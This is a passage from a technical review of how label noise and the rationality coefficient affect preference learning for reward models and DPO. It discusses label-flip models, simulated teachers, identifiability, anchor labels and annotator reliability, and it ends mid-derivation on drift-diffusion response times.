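| Data and language model | Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
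|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | 0% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| HH_Golden, Pythia-1B | 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 40% | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

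A language model also compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. With 40% of the labels flipped, Mistral-7B won 59% of these comparisons after FA-DPO and 35% after DPO. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, the figures were closer, at 70% and 64%, even though DPO's ranking accuracy had fallen almost to chance.

These results reflect how the flips were simulated more than they reflect human error. Xu and colleagues built a logistic model on the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, tuned it to give the desired overall flip rate, and flipped every label whose flip probability was 0.8 or higher. Once the features and threshold are fixed, the flips are deterministic, so the true ε is 0 for some comparisons and 1 for the rest, with a linear boundary in feature space separating the two groups. A logistic model that finds this boundary can reverse the flips, which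 would explain why FA-DPO ranked UltraFeedback test pairs as accurately with 40% of the labels flipped as with 20%.

Xu and colleagues limited the fitted flip model to the length features, so that it could not match the true rule exactly. But its predicted probabilities still closely followed the true ones, which suggests that length determined much of the rule. They also removed UltraFeedback pairs with similar scores before adding flips, so the tests with flips leave out many of the close comparisons on which human labellers are probably least reliable.

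The tests without added flips are a better guide to natural errors, and in those FA-DPO used all its features. Its ranking accuracy was higher than the best competitor's by 2.3 percentage points on UltraFeedback and 0.4 points on HH_Golden. Its win rate was 0.15 points lower than the best competitor's on UltraFeedback and 0.35 points higher on HH_Golden. With 1,000 prompts per test, win-rate differences this small could easily be chance. The accuracy gain on UltraFeedback is more promising, but the same AI model scored the training and test data, so both sets of labels share any systematic errors it made.

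#### What the proofs assume

Xu and colleagues prove two theorems about FA-DPO. First, training on flipped labels gives the same optimal preference model as training on clean ones if the correct ε(q) is already known and never equals one half. Second, gradient descent converges quickly to the right weights for the flip model if the language model already predicts the clean preferences correctly, the features are varied enough, and no clean preference is close to 50–50.

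Each theorem therefore assumes that the other half of the problem is solved, and neither covers training that estimates both halves together. The flip model's step is also harder than the ordinary logistic regression to which Xu and colleagues compare it, because nobody observes the flips and the loss isn't convex in w, for the same reason as with the log-linear coefficient. The convergence argument therefore holds only near the right answer.

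The warm-up is meant to bring the language model close enough, but it trains the model on the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues point out that ordinary DPO finds the right direction if flips are independent of the features and the features are symmetrically distributed, but that flips that depend on the features, which FA-DPO was designed for, can mislead it even when they affect a minority of labels.

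### Simulated teachers in control tasks

Researchers who train simulated robots can study flips more directly, because they know the true reward. A simulated teacher in the *B-Pref* benchmark can choose by the softmax rule, reverse answers at a constant rate, give more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning, skip queries in which both clips are poor, or call similar clips equal. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) still uses this noise to test personalised robot policies.

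Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the constant flip rate with one that depends on the two clips. Their teacher knows which clip has the higher true reward, and flips then corrupt 10% to 40% of its answers. They chose the flips in several ways:

- Similarity noise makes flips more likely when the clips are alike, as measured by the distance between the raw trajectories or between compressed representations of them.
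- Magnitude noise depends on how much the clips differ in some physical quantity, such as the torque at the robot's joints.
- Margin noise flips the answers to those queries on which the reward model being trained is least certain.
- Hybrid noise combines margin noise with one of the others.

They tested RIME, a 2024 method that was built for constant flip rates. It keeps labels that agree reasonably well with the current reward model and reverses those that contradict it most. The following are average final scores over five runs with 30% noise (higher is better, but scores from different tasks aren't comparable):

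| Task | Constant rate | Magnitude | Similarity (raw distance) | Margin | Hybrid of margin and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 625 | 517 | 498 | 369 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 | 440 | 381 | 182 | 295 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 216 | 214 | 195 | 156 |
| Sweep Into | 1,718 | 3,897 | 197 | 1,618 | 385 |
| Hammer | 2,391 | 1,477 | 851 | 860 | 821 |
| Button Press | 2,782 | 3,477 | 1,306 | 865 | 1,124 |

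Margin noise did the clearest damage. With 40% noise, RIME scored 309 on HalfCheetah under a constant flip rate and 2 under margin noise. RIME detects errors by looking for labels that contradict the reward model, so it can't detect them when the reward model is uncertain. Magnitude noise was often easier to handle than a constant flip rate, perhaps because the wrong labels shared an obvious feature.

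Many of the other differences are uncertain. The standard deviation for Sweep Into under a constant rate was 2,078, larger than the average score. Across the three walking and running tasks, the feature-dependent types gave a lower average score than a constant rate in 83% of cases with 10% noise, but in only 46% with 20% noise. Li and colleagues also tuned the mix of margin and magnitude noise in the hybrid type separately for each task and noise rate, which may make that type look more reliably harmful than it is.

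Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three algorithms that do not remove noise: PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If the four algorithms were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah figure supports their conclusion that explicit noise removal fails to generalise.

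When the researchers gave the algorithm the kind of query the teacher got wrong and the error rate, it could drop the most suspect comparisons and consistently beat ordinary RIME. With 30% or 40% noise, even dropping the more suspect half of the data helped. In a real project, researchers would first have to learn which queries are suspect.

### Flips on close calls

Margin noise makes the simulated teacher reverse every answer when the margin between two options is below a threshold, so ε is 1 there. People also make more mistakes when two options are close, but a person who cannot tell them apart is still right half the time. Reversing every answer gives the reward model consistent evidence for the wrong ranking.

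*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a similar test on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. The test swapped the labels of either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed the smaller reward model's preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% for swapping the large-margin pairs. Randomly swapping half of all labels, which leaves no information in them, changed its preference on 44%. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are far more damaging than the same number of errors on clear ones, but this test too makes every label in the ambiguous group wrong.

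A test with less artificial errors suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues asked a small vision-language model to judge which of two images showed a pole better balanced on a cart. It was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on similar images. The controller trained on its answers scored −201, while one trained on labels flipped at a constant probability, with the same overall error rate, scored −2,237 (scores nearer zero are better). Mistakes between nearly equal options did little harm here, presumably because the model still judged the clear cases correctly. Larger models' answers produced worse controllers than constant-rate flips did, though each of those results comes from a single run.

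Flips can also depend on a feature unrelated to how close the two options are. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained language models on pairs with labels flipped according to length, so that shorter answers seemed better. When at least 20% of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO, which guards against noise at one global level, did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Guarantees under noisy preferences

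The amount of data needed to overcome flips depends on the flip rate and on how well a language model separates the prompts. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove a bound for DPO and several related losses. They consider two equal groups of prompts, with answer "+" preferred in one group and answer "−" in the other. The language model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions, and each group clusters around its own centre. A number γ measures how tight the clusters are.

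Suppose labellers flip each of N labels with the same probability ε. If the centres are far enough apart, then after a limited amount of training the share of new prompts on which the model prefers the wrong answer is, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{provided that}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

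where c is a constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in the bound on the left, so tight clusters and enough data keep errors rare even at high flip rates. The data requirement, however, grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies this by 16, and halving γ multiplies it by 4.

Im and Li checked the pattern by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements that either fit or don't fit a personality trait. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for a trait whose two groups of statements lay far apart in the model's representation than for one whose groups lay closer together. Developers can measure this separation before training, but it depends on both the model and the data.

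The same paper covers noise that depends on distance from the boundary between the groups. Labellers choose the right answer with probability σ(Δ/ω), so ω is a temperature and mistakes are most common near the boundary. Im and Li show that almost the same bound holds if ε is replaced by an equivalent flip rate. This works because in thousands of dimensions nearly all points in such a cluster are about the same distance from the boundary, so the temperature gives them nearly the same error rate. Preference data with both small and large gaps would not have this property.

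Im and Li also expect the bound to hold when each comparison has its own flip probability, with ε set to the average, because their proof only requires controlling the number of flipped labels. That is safe if the flips are independent of the prompts' positions. But if labellers flip 60% of the labels in one group and none in the other, the average is 30%, yet most labels in the first group are wrong. If the groups' centres are also at right angles, the first training step moves the model towards the wrong answer for nearly all of the first group.

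## What choices can and cannot reveal about reward and noise

More data reduces random error, but it cannot help distinguish between two explanations that predict exactly the same choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) therefore defines identifiability using an infinite dataset that covers every query repeatedly. A model of choice is identifiable if this dataset contains enough information to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one.

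Some ambiguity is harmless under this definition. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) likewise treats two models as indistinguishable if their predictions differ only by an inverse temperature. Ambiguity about the relative sizes of reward gaps is more harmful, and a query-dependent coefficient can create a lot of it.

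### A free coefficient leaves only the ranking

Suppose each query may have any positive β of its own. Let P(a,b) be the share of answers that favour a over b, and assume it is never exactly 0 or 1. Take any reward function r that ranks the options as the majority does, so that r(a) > r(b) whenever P(a,b) is above one half, and r(a) = r(b) whenever it equals one half. For each pair with unequal rewards, set

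$$\beta(a,b) = \frac{\operatorname{logit} P(a,b)}{r(a)-r(b)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The numerator and denominator of β have the same sign, so β is positive. Multiplying β by the reward gap gives logit P(a,b), so the softmax rule reproduces the observed share exactly. Any β fits pairs with equal rewards.

Conversely, a positive β makes people favour a only if r(a) is larger, so every reward function that fits must have this ranking. Choices therefore determine the ranking of the options and nothing else about their rewards. (If majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, no reward function fits at all.)

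A ranking is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but not for decisions under risk. Suppose people rank a fast delivery above a slow one and a slow one above a broken parcel. Rewards of 10, 8 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 10, 2 and 0. A delivery robot could choose between a certain slow delivery and a shortcut that leads to a fast delivery half the time and a broken parcel the other half. The shortcut's average reward is 5, so the robot should avoid it if a slow delivery is worth 8 and take it if a slow delivery is worth 2.

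Free flip probabilities lead to nearly the same result. Fix β at 1 and let each query have its own ε, at least 0 and below one half. If the majority favours a, solving the flip formula for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sigma(\Delta) - P}{2\sigma(\Delta) - 1}$$

The flip rate is below one half because the agreement P is above one half, and it is non-negative as long as the gap Δ is at least logit P. Flips of this kind can only reduce agreement, so the gap must be at least as large as the one that would produce the same agreement without flips. With 75% agreement, a gap of 1.10 requires no flips, a gap of 2 requires a flip rate of 17%, and a gap of 10 requires a rate of almost 25%.

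This minimum doesn't restrict the relative sizes of the gaps, because with a finite number of options, a researcher can multiply any correctly ranked reward function by a number large enough to raise every gap above its minimum. If ε may exceed one half, or β may be negative, the choices don't even determine the ranking.

### An example with two attributes

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much people value brevity and accuracy in a chatbot's answers. Some queries offer two answers that differ only by one unit of brevity, and 88% of labellers choose the shorter one. Other queries offer two answers that differ only by one unit of accuracy, and 62% choose the more accurate one. Two explanations fit these figures equally well:

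| | Equal weights, unequal noise | Unequal weights, equal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on brevity | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on accuracy | 1 | 0.5 |
| β when brevity differs | 2 | 1 |
| β when accuracy differs | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share choosing the shorter answer | 88% | 88% |
| Share choosing the more accurate answer | 62% | 62% |
| Share choosing one unit of brevity over one of accuracy | 50% | 82% |

People may value both attributes equally but find facts harder to check than length, or they may care four times as much about brevity. A developer who wrongly accepts the second explanation will train the chatbot to leave out correct information to save words.

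These are two of infinitely many possibilities, because any positive weights fit if β is 2 divided by the weight on brevity in the easy queries and 0.5 divided by the weight on accuracy in the hard ones. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* calls a weight non-identifiable over a range if every value in the range belongs to some model that fits equally well. Here, brevity's share of the total weight is non-identifiable over the whole range between 0 and 1.

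The last row of the table shows how to separate the two explanations. If one answer is a unit shorter and the other a unit more accurate, equal weights on brevity and accuracy give a reward gap of zero, so people split evenly at any β. Weights of 2 on brevity and 0.5 on accuracy give a gap of 1.5, so 82% choose the shorter answer at β = 1.

An observed share of 82% would rule out equal weights but would not prove that the weights are 2 and 0.5, because weights of 1.2 and 1 would also fit if β were 7.5 for the new query. The researcher can learn more by increasing the accuracy advantage until people split evenly. That happens at one unit if the weights are equal and at four if they are 2 and 0.5. The balance point is the same at every positive β, so the researcher doesn't need a noise model to find it.

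This method requires the reward to be a weighted sum of the attributes. It also fails if people simplify hard choices. For example, a labeller who gives up on checking facts and chooses the shorter answer will make brevity look more valuable than it is, and no value of β can correct for that.

### Features that affect only the noise

If trade-off queries aren't available, a researcher can look for something that changes the noise but not the reward. Suppose 88% of labellers choose the better of two answers when they have plenty of time, but only 62% do under a time limit. The answers are the same in both cases, so the reward gap is the same. The log-odds fall from about 2 to about 0.5, so β must be about four times as high without the time limit. This assumes that the time limit only makes people less accurate and doesn't change the criteria they use to judge the answers.

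A feature that may affect both the reward and the rationality coefficient β does not help separate them. If people agree less about long answers, β may fall with length, or the reward gaps between long answers may be smaller. An analyst who allows for both can separate them only by assuming specific forms for the two functions, such as a linear reward and a log-linear β.

Reward and noise are harder to separate when the reward function is a language model, because it takes the prompt as an input. Khorasani and colleagues note that multiplying a prompt's rewards and its noise scale by the same factor changes no choice probability. That factor can be different for every prompt. A large neural network can represent many such changes, so the scale it learns depends on its architecture and training penalties as well as on the data.

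Two results in the same paper show how a fitted scale can vary between prompts without any difference in noise. In the first, two prompts have identical data, yet under a weak penalty the loss falls when the fit raises one prompt's scale and lowers the other's. In the second, two prompts differ only in that response lengths vary more for one of them. That prompt gets the higher scale if the model adds up evidence over all the words of a response. Dividing the total by the response's length removes this effect.

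Some restrictions on β narrow the possible rewards without identifying a single answer. The moderate utility model requires 1/β to be a distance between the options, so it must satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B, 80% choose B over C, and 70% choose A over C. Given the first two percentages, a global β would predict 86% for the third, so it doesn't fit. If β can vary freely between pairs, the reward gap between B and C could be any multiple of the gap between A and B. Under the moderate utility model, it must be between 0.68 and 2.8 times as large. That would rule out the more extreme rewards, but only if the restriction is true of people.

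### Several people with one reward

Lerner's remedy, fitting his state-dependent model to several people who share a reward, relies on the model's bilinear form. Without a restriction on β, adding people doesn't reveal the size of the reward gap. If two people face the same query, the ratio of their log-odds equals the ratio of their coefficients, because the gap cancels. But halving the gap and doubling both coefficients leaves every choice probability unchanged.

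One person with a constant β would be enough to separate reward from noise. Suppose an expert chooses the better answer 88% of the time in both the brevity and accuracy queries, while other labellers do so 88% of the time for brevity and 62% for accuracy. If the expert is equally reliable on both, the two reward gaps must be equal, so the other labellers' β for accuracy must be about a quarter of their β for brevity. But the expert may find accuracy harder to judge and care about it more, and the expert's choices on these queries can't rule that out. The comparison also fails if the expert wants something different from the other labellers, because the expert's reward gaps then differ from theirs.

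### Scale and taste in econometrics

Econometricians face a similar problem. Their models give each person a coefficient for every attribute, such as the time and cost of a journey, and a scale, which plays the role of β. Coefficients differ between people, and econometricians have long disagreed about how much of this variation reflects taste and how much reflects scale.

Swait and Louviere addressed the problem for groups of people in 1993. If two groups have the same tastes but different scales, one group's coefficients should all be the same multiple of the other's. For example, coefficients of 2 for time and 1 for cost in one group would match 1 and 0.5 in the other, whereas 1 and 2 would point to different tastes. Even in the first case, the second group might care half as much about both time and cost.

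Later researchers tried to separate scale from taste when nothing observable explains either. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig and colleagues, 2010) responds to an argument by Louviere and others that much of the apparent variation in taste is only variation in scale. The model multiplies each person's coefficients by a random scale. Its special cases include a model in which only scale varies and the mixed logit, in which the coefficients vary without a separate scale. Fiebig and colleagues fitted all three models to ten datasets. Greene and Hensher (2010), in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, also examined models with both kinds of variation.

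Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that attempts to separate differences in scale from differences in taste were misguided. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of scale and taste. Scale multiplies all of a person's coefficients by the same factor, so a mixed logit that allows correlated coefficients already includes differences in scale. Adding a separate random scale mainly changes the shape of the coefficient distribution. If the larger model fits better, it may do so because the new shape suits the data.

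Hess and Rose point out that when a fitted model shows variation in scale but not in tastes, the scale term may have absorbed differences in taste that the assumed distributions couldn't represent.

In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) use energy-efficient appliances to illustrate the problem. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which makes the two coefficients positively correlated. Differences in scale also push the correlation up, but people who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which pushes it down. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, the data don't show how much each cause contributed. With ten coefficients, a full mixed logit has 45 correlations to estimate. The usual form of the generalised model has a single parameter for all of them, which picks up correlation from any source, not only scale.

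They also define a person's scale as low if factors outside the model strongly affect that person's choices. Those factors needn't be mistakes. If a labeller cares about humour but the reward function only measures brevity and accuracy, the labeller's choices will look noisy even if they follow the labeller's values perfectly.

Hess and Rose exempt models that tie scale to something measured, such as a feature of the person or of the choice. Most query-dependent coefficients are of this kind. But they warn that unmodelled differences in taste can still appear as differences in scale in such models, as may happen with brevity and accuracy. They also accept that a second measurement can help, and response times are one candidate.

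If scale differs only between people, it cancels from the ratio of any one person's coefficients, so that person's trade-offs between time and cost remain identifiable. Scale still matters when a researcher adds up the rewards of many people, because small coefficients may reflect weak preferences or noisy choices. If scale differs between queries, even one person's trade-offs may be ambiguous.

### Stated strengths as known margins

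Another remedy is to ask people for more than a choice. In the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, annotators also rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues convert each rating into a margin c, a fixed amount of reward, and use it to define a score for each comparison:

$$t = \frac{\Delta - c}{s}$$

Here Δ is the reward gap in favour of the chosen response and s is the prompt's noise scale. Without a margin, doubling both Δ and s leaves the score unchanged. A known margin stays fixed when they double, so the scale may be identifiable.

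Their Theorem 4.1 states exactly when it does. For one prompt with a single scale s, the scores determine s and every reward gap if and only if there is no function h that gives each response a number such that

$$c = h(\text{chosen}) - h(\text{rejected})$$

for every comparison. In other words, the margins must not behave like differences in reward.

To see why, suppose a second set of rewards r̃ with scale ks gives the same scores as r with scale s. Then each new gap must equal kΔ + (1 − k)c. If k isn't 1, the function h = (r̃ − kr)/(1 − k) reproduces every margin, which contradicts the condition. Conversely, if such an h exists, the rewards kr + (1 − k)h with scale ks give the same scores for any positive k.

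Suppose response X is better than Y by 2 and Y is better than Z by 1, so X is better than Z by 3. Let s = 2, and let each pair's score be its reward gap minus its margin, divided by s. If all three margins are 1, the scores for XY, YZ and XZ are 0.5, 0 and 1. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the reward gaps and leaves −1/s. The result is −0.5, so s must be 2. If the margin between X and Z is 2 instead, the third score is 0.5 and the same calculation gives zero for any s. A scale of 4 with gaps of 3, 1 and 4 then fits the scores equally well.

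Few prompts in existing data meet the condition. A single comparison between two different responses is never enough, because the prompt needs a closed loop of comparisons, as in the example, or the same pair with two different margins. Excluding records that compare a response with itself, Khorasani and colleagues found no such prompts among the 6,765 in their HelpSteer2 training data and 12 among the 22,756 in HelpSteer3.

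The paper also warns that its theorem doesn't cover its estimator. The theorem takes the scores as given, but a dataset contains only choices and strength ratings.

The theorem also assumes that margins are in units of reward. If annotators instead rate how obvious the difference looks, the margin is in units of noise and the score becomes Δ/s − c. Doubling both Δ and s then does not change the score, so we cannot infer the scale from the margins.

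Khorasani and colleagues checked whether strength ratings in HelpSteer3 carry any information. They set aside one annotator's rating and kept the cases in which the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with the others in all 2,065 cases where their average rating was at least 2.5, and in 96% of cases where it was 1.5 or lower. Strong ratings predict agreement, but Khorasani and colleagues note that this doesn't show whether such ratings reflect a larger reward gap or a larger gap relative to the noise.

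### Two quality thresholds per response

Fang and colleagues use ratings of individual responses to identify each response's mean reward r and standard deviation s in the Gaussian reward model. They prove that comparisons alone can't identify these values, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive constant leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. Adding the same constant to every mean also leaves them unchanged.

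In practice the ambiguity is usually worse. People compare responses to the same prompt, so the constants can differ between prompts. And when a prompt has only one pair of responses, as nearly all do in HelpSteer2, a single choice probability has to determine two means and two standard deviations.

Their remedy is to ask whether each response exceeds two fixed quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, with τ₁ the lower. They call the answers anchor labels. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a person's impression of the response exceeds each threshold. Converting them to z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂) gives two equations in two unknowns, with the solution

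$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of impressions of a response exceed the lower threshold and 16% exceed the higher one, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With 69% and 31% instead, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

Fang and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with known means and standard deviations. The model with anchors recovered both, and it outperformed the ordinary Gaussian model even after they corrupted 40% of the anchor labels. The simulated anchors came from the same distributions as the simulated choices, as the proof requires.

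#### Whose variance the model learns

The real datasets had no suitable ratings of individual responses, so Fang and colleagues generated the anchor labels with other models. They scored every response with either a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models acting as a judge, then set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

This changes what the variance means. In the proof, the anchor labels for a response vary because people's impressions of it vary. A reward model always gives a response the same score, so the true q₁ and q₂ are each either 0 or 1. To the extent that the anchors determine s, s measures how hard it is to predict the outside model's rating from the text rather than how much people disagree.

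Human disagreement still has some influence, because the training loss also includes the share of annotators who chose each response. But in the PersonalLLM dataset, even the ten annotators are reward models. Fang and colleagues report that anchors weakened the strong correlation between the estimated means and standard deviations. This suggests the two outputs measure different things, but it doesn't show that the standard deviations measure human noise.

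#### Results with anchors

The trained models then had to pick the better response in pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The following accuracies are for several training sets and sizes of language model, with the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares:

| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
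| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Without anchors, the Gaussian model was about as accurate as Bradley–Terry, so learning a variance alone did little to improve accuracy. Anchors helped most on MultiPref, where the other models did worst. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, PPE-P. The best 8B model with anchors beat the best one without them by 0.4 points after training on MultiPref and 1.4 points after training on HelpSteer2.

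The gains may have little to do with identifying the variance. The Skywork model by itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, higher than any model in the table, so its anchor labels contain information about quality that the preference data may lack. None of the baselines had access to those labels, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same comparisons and quality labels would be a fairer baseline. But copying the outside model doesn't fully explain the gains, since the 8B model trained on MultiPref with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels scored slightly higher than the 81.7% that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores by itself.

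The learned variance helped choose answers. For each of 500 prompts, Fang and colleagues generated up to 64 candidates, picked one with the trained reward model, and had a separate reward model grade it. Picking by a low quantile of the predicted reward, which penalises a high standard deviation, gave better answers on average. This result is consistent with s measuring either human disagreement or the reward model's own uncertainty about quality.

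Anchor labels from several people per response would be closer to what the proof assumes. Everyone would need to apply the same thresholds, because otherwise differences in strictness would look like noise. The errors in a person's ratings would also need to be as large as the errors in their comparisons, and independent between responses. If the errors are correlated, as they are for the child's two bicycles, a model with a parameter for the correlation could estimate it from choices, given accurate ratings.

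## Estimating reliability from signals other than the label

Choices alone cannot separate noise from reward, so estimating β(q) requires other evidence about reliability. Researchers have tried using the labeller's expertise, the predicted difficulty of the query, the time the labeller takes to answer, and a language model's assessment of whether the answer shows a cognitive bias.

### The labeller's expertise

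Someone who has learned to compare summaries of news articles may be less reliable on summaries of Reddit posts. Daniels-Koch and Freedman model this kind of specialisation by giving each teacher i a coefficient that peaks at one kind of query and falls off around it like a bell curve:

$$\beta_i(q) = \exp\big(-\lVert b\,(g(q)-c_i)\rVert^2\big)$$

Here g(q) is a list of measurements of the two clips in the query, c_i is the centre of the teacher's expertise, and b sets how narrow that expertise is. (The formula as printed lacks the minus sign, which a bell curve needs.)

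Suppose a single number describes each clip, b is 1, and one teacher specialises in clips near 0 and another in clips near 2. For a pair of clips at 0, the first teacher has β = 1 and picks the better clip 88% of the time at a reward gap of 2. For a pair with one clip at 0 and the other at 2, both teachers have β = 0.018 and are right 51% of the time at the same gap. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call the second pair an inter-domain query, because it falls outside every teacher's expertise.

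They tested the model on two simulated control tasks with four artificial teachers. For each query, the learning system asked either a random teacher or the one with the highest β. It chose queries on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, queries whose two clips were similar (to avoid inter-domain queries), or queries that scored well on both counts. The following are average final scores and standard deviations over five runs:

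| Teacher | Queries | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the best teacher clearly helped on the walking task. On cartpole, results varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain with five runs per method, and the differences between ways of choosing queries were even smaller.

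The teacher with the highest β isn't always the best choice, as Barnett and colleagues found with two teachers. If the researcher knows β, the information one answer gives about the size of the gap Δ is β²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)). For a fixed gap, this is largest when βΔ is about 2.4, where the teacher is right 92% of the time. A more reliable teacher reveals less about the size of the gap but more about which option is better.

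The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers gave the system each teacher's β function. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody could do this with real people, and suggest estimating expertise from how much a teacher's answers vary across similar queries. Their comparison varied only who answered and what the system asked, so it also doesn't show whether putting β(q) into the loss improves the reward function.

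Other researchers estimate each person's reliability from the labels themselves. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* adds a competence parameter for each crowdworker to the Bradley–Terry model and fits it jointly with the rewards. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) also use labels to score the reliability of annotators in the MultiPref dataset. The scores average 0.646, and most lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Some annotators score below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that this was mainly because those annotators had labelled very few examples.

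An annotator who is right 70% of the time has a 16% chance of getting at most two of five labels right, but almost no chance of getting at most 20 of 50 right. A coefficient that depends on both the person and the subject would need enough labels from each person on each subject to estimate it reliably. Qualifications, or a short test with known answers, may therefore be a more practical measure of expertise.

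### Predicted difficulty

A researcher can also predict how hard a query will be for a typical labeller, as Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) do in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*. They are concerned that reward models often put too much weight on an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little on whether it is factually correct. They think a major cause is that labellers can't judge the answers accurately, because they lack knowledge or resources or have cognitive biases.

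Other remedies include asking labellers only easy questions, giving them an AI assistant, and relying mostly on AI feedback. Singhal and colleagues instead adjust the Bradley–Terry model for how well a labeller's answer is expected to match their true preferences. Horter and colleagues describe this method as adjusting the rationality coefficient β for the query's difficulty, estimated from signals such as clicks, time spent or a model's prediction. In a setting where labellers were likely to be unreliable, Singhal and colleagues found that their preference models gave factuality more weight than models trained with existing methods did.

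Lowering β raises the reward gap that the same labels imply. If the researcher lowers β for queries that depend on facts that are hard to judge, but not for easy queries whose responses differ only in length, the learned reward gives accuracy more weight relative to length.

Increasing the weight on factuality helps only up to a point, because setting β too low makes the implied reward gap too large. Detecting this error requires comparing the learned weights with known ones, since a test of whether the weight on factuality has increased would miss it.

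To set β correctly, a researcher has to convert a difficulty score into a coefficient. The log-linear form does this with β(q) = exp(w₀ − w₁d(q)), where d(q) is the predicted difficulty. Suppose labellers answer calibration queries that have right answers and equal reward gaps. If they are right 88% of the time when d is 0 and 62% when d is 1, β falls from 2 to 0.5, so w₁ is ln 4, or about 1.39.

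The difficulty score needs to measure more than how close the options are in value. A model that learns to predict disagreement between labellers will give high difficulty scores to pairs of nearly equal answers. The softmax rule already predicts disagreement on those pairs, so lowering β for them would count the closeness twice and overestimate a gap that is small. Enke and Shubatt's complexity index mostly avoids this problem because closeness plays only a small part in it.

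Lowering β for hard queries helps if difficulty makes people choose more randomly. But labellers who find the facts difficult to check may instead judge by the wrong criterion, such as length. Lowering β then enlarges the error, as it does in the Linda problem.

### What response times add

People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close in value. Response times are very easy to record and, unlike ratings, require no extra effort from labellers.

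Psychologists often explain the pattern with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it clearly favours one option. The evidence starts at zero and at time τ equals

$$X(\tau) = v\tau + W(\tau)$$

where v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence for option A builds up, and W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at a, and B when it reaches −a. A higher barrier means a more cautious person, who takes longer but chooses more consistently.

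Both the choice probability and the average decision time follow from two quantities whose averages stay constant over time. One is exp(−2vX(τ)), which averages 1 at every moment because the effects of the drift and the randomness cancel exactly. This remains true at the moment of choice, when X is a with probability P and −a otherwise, so

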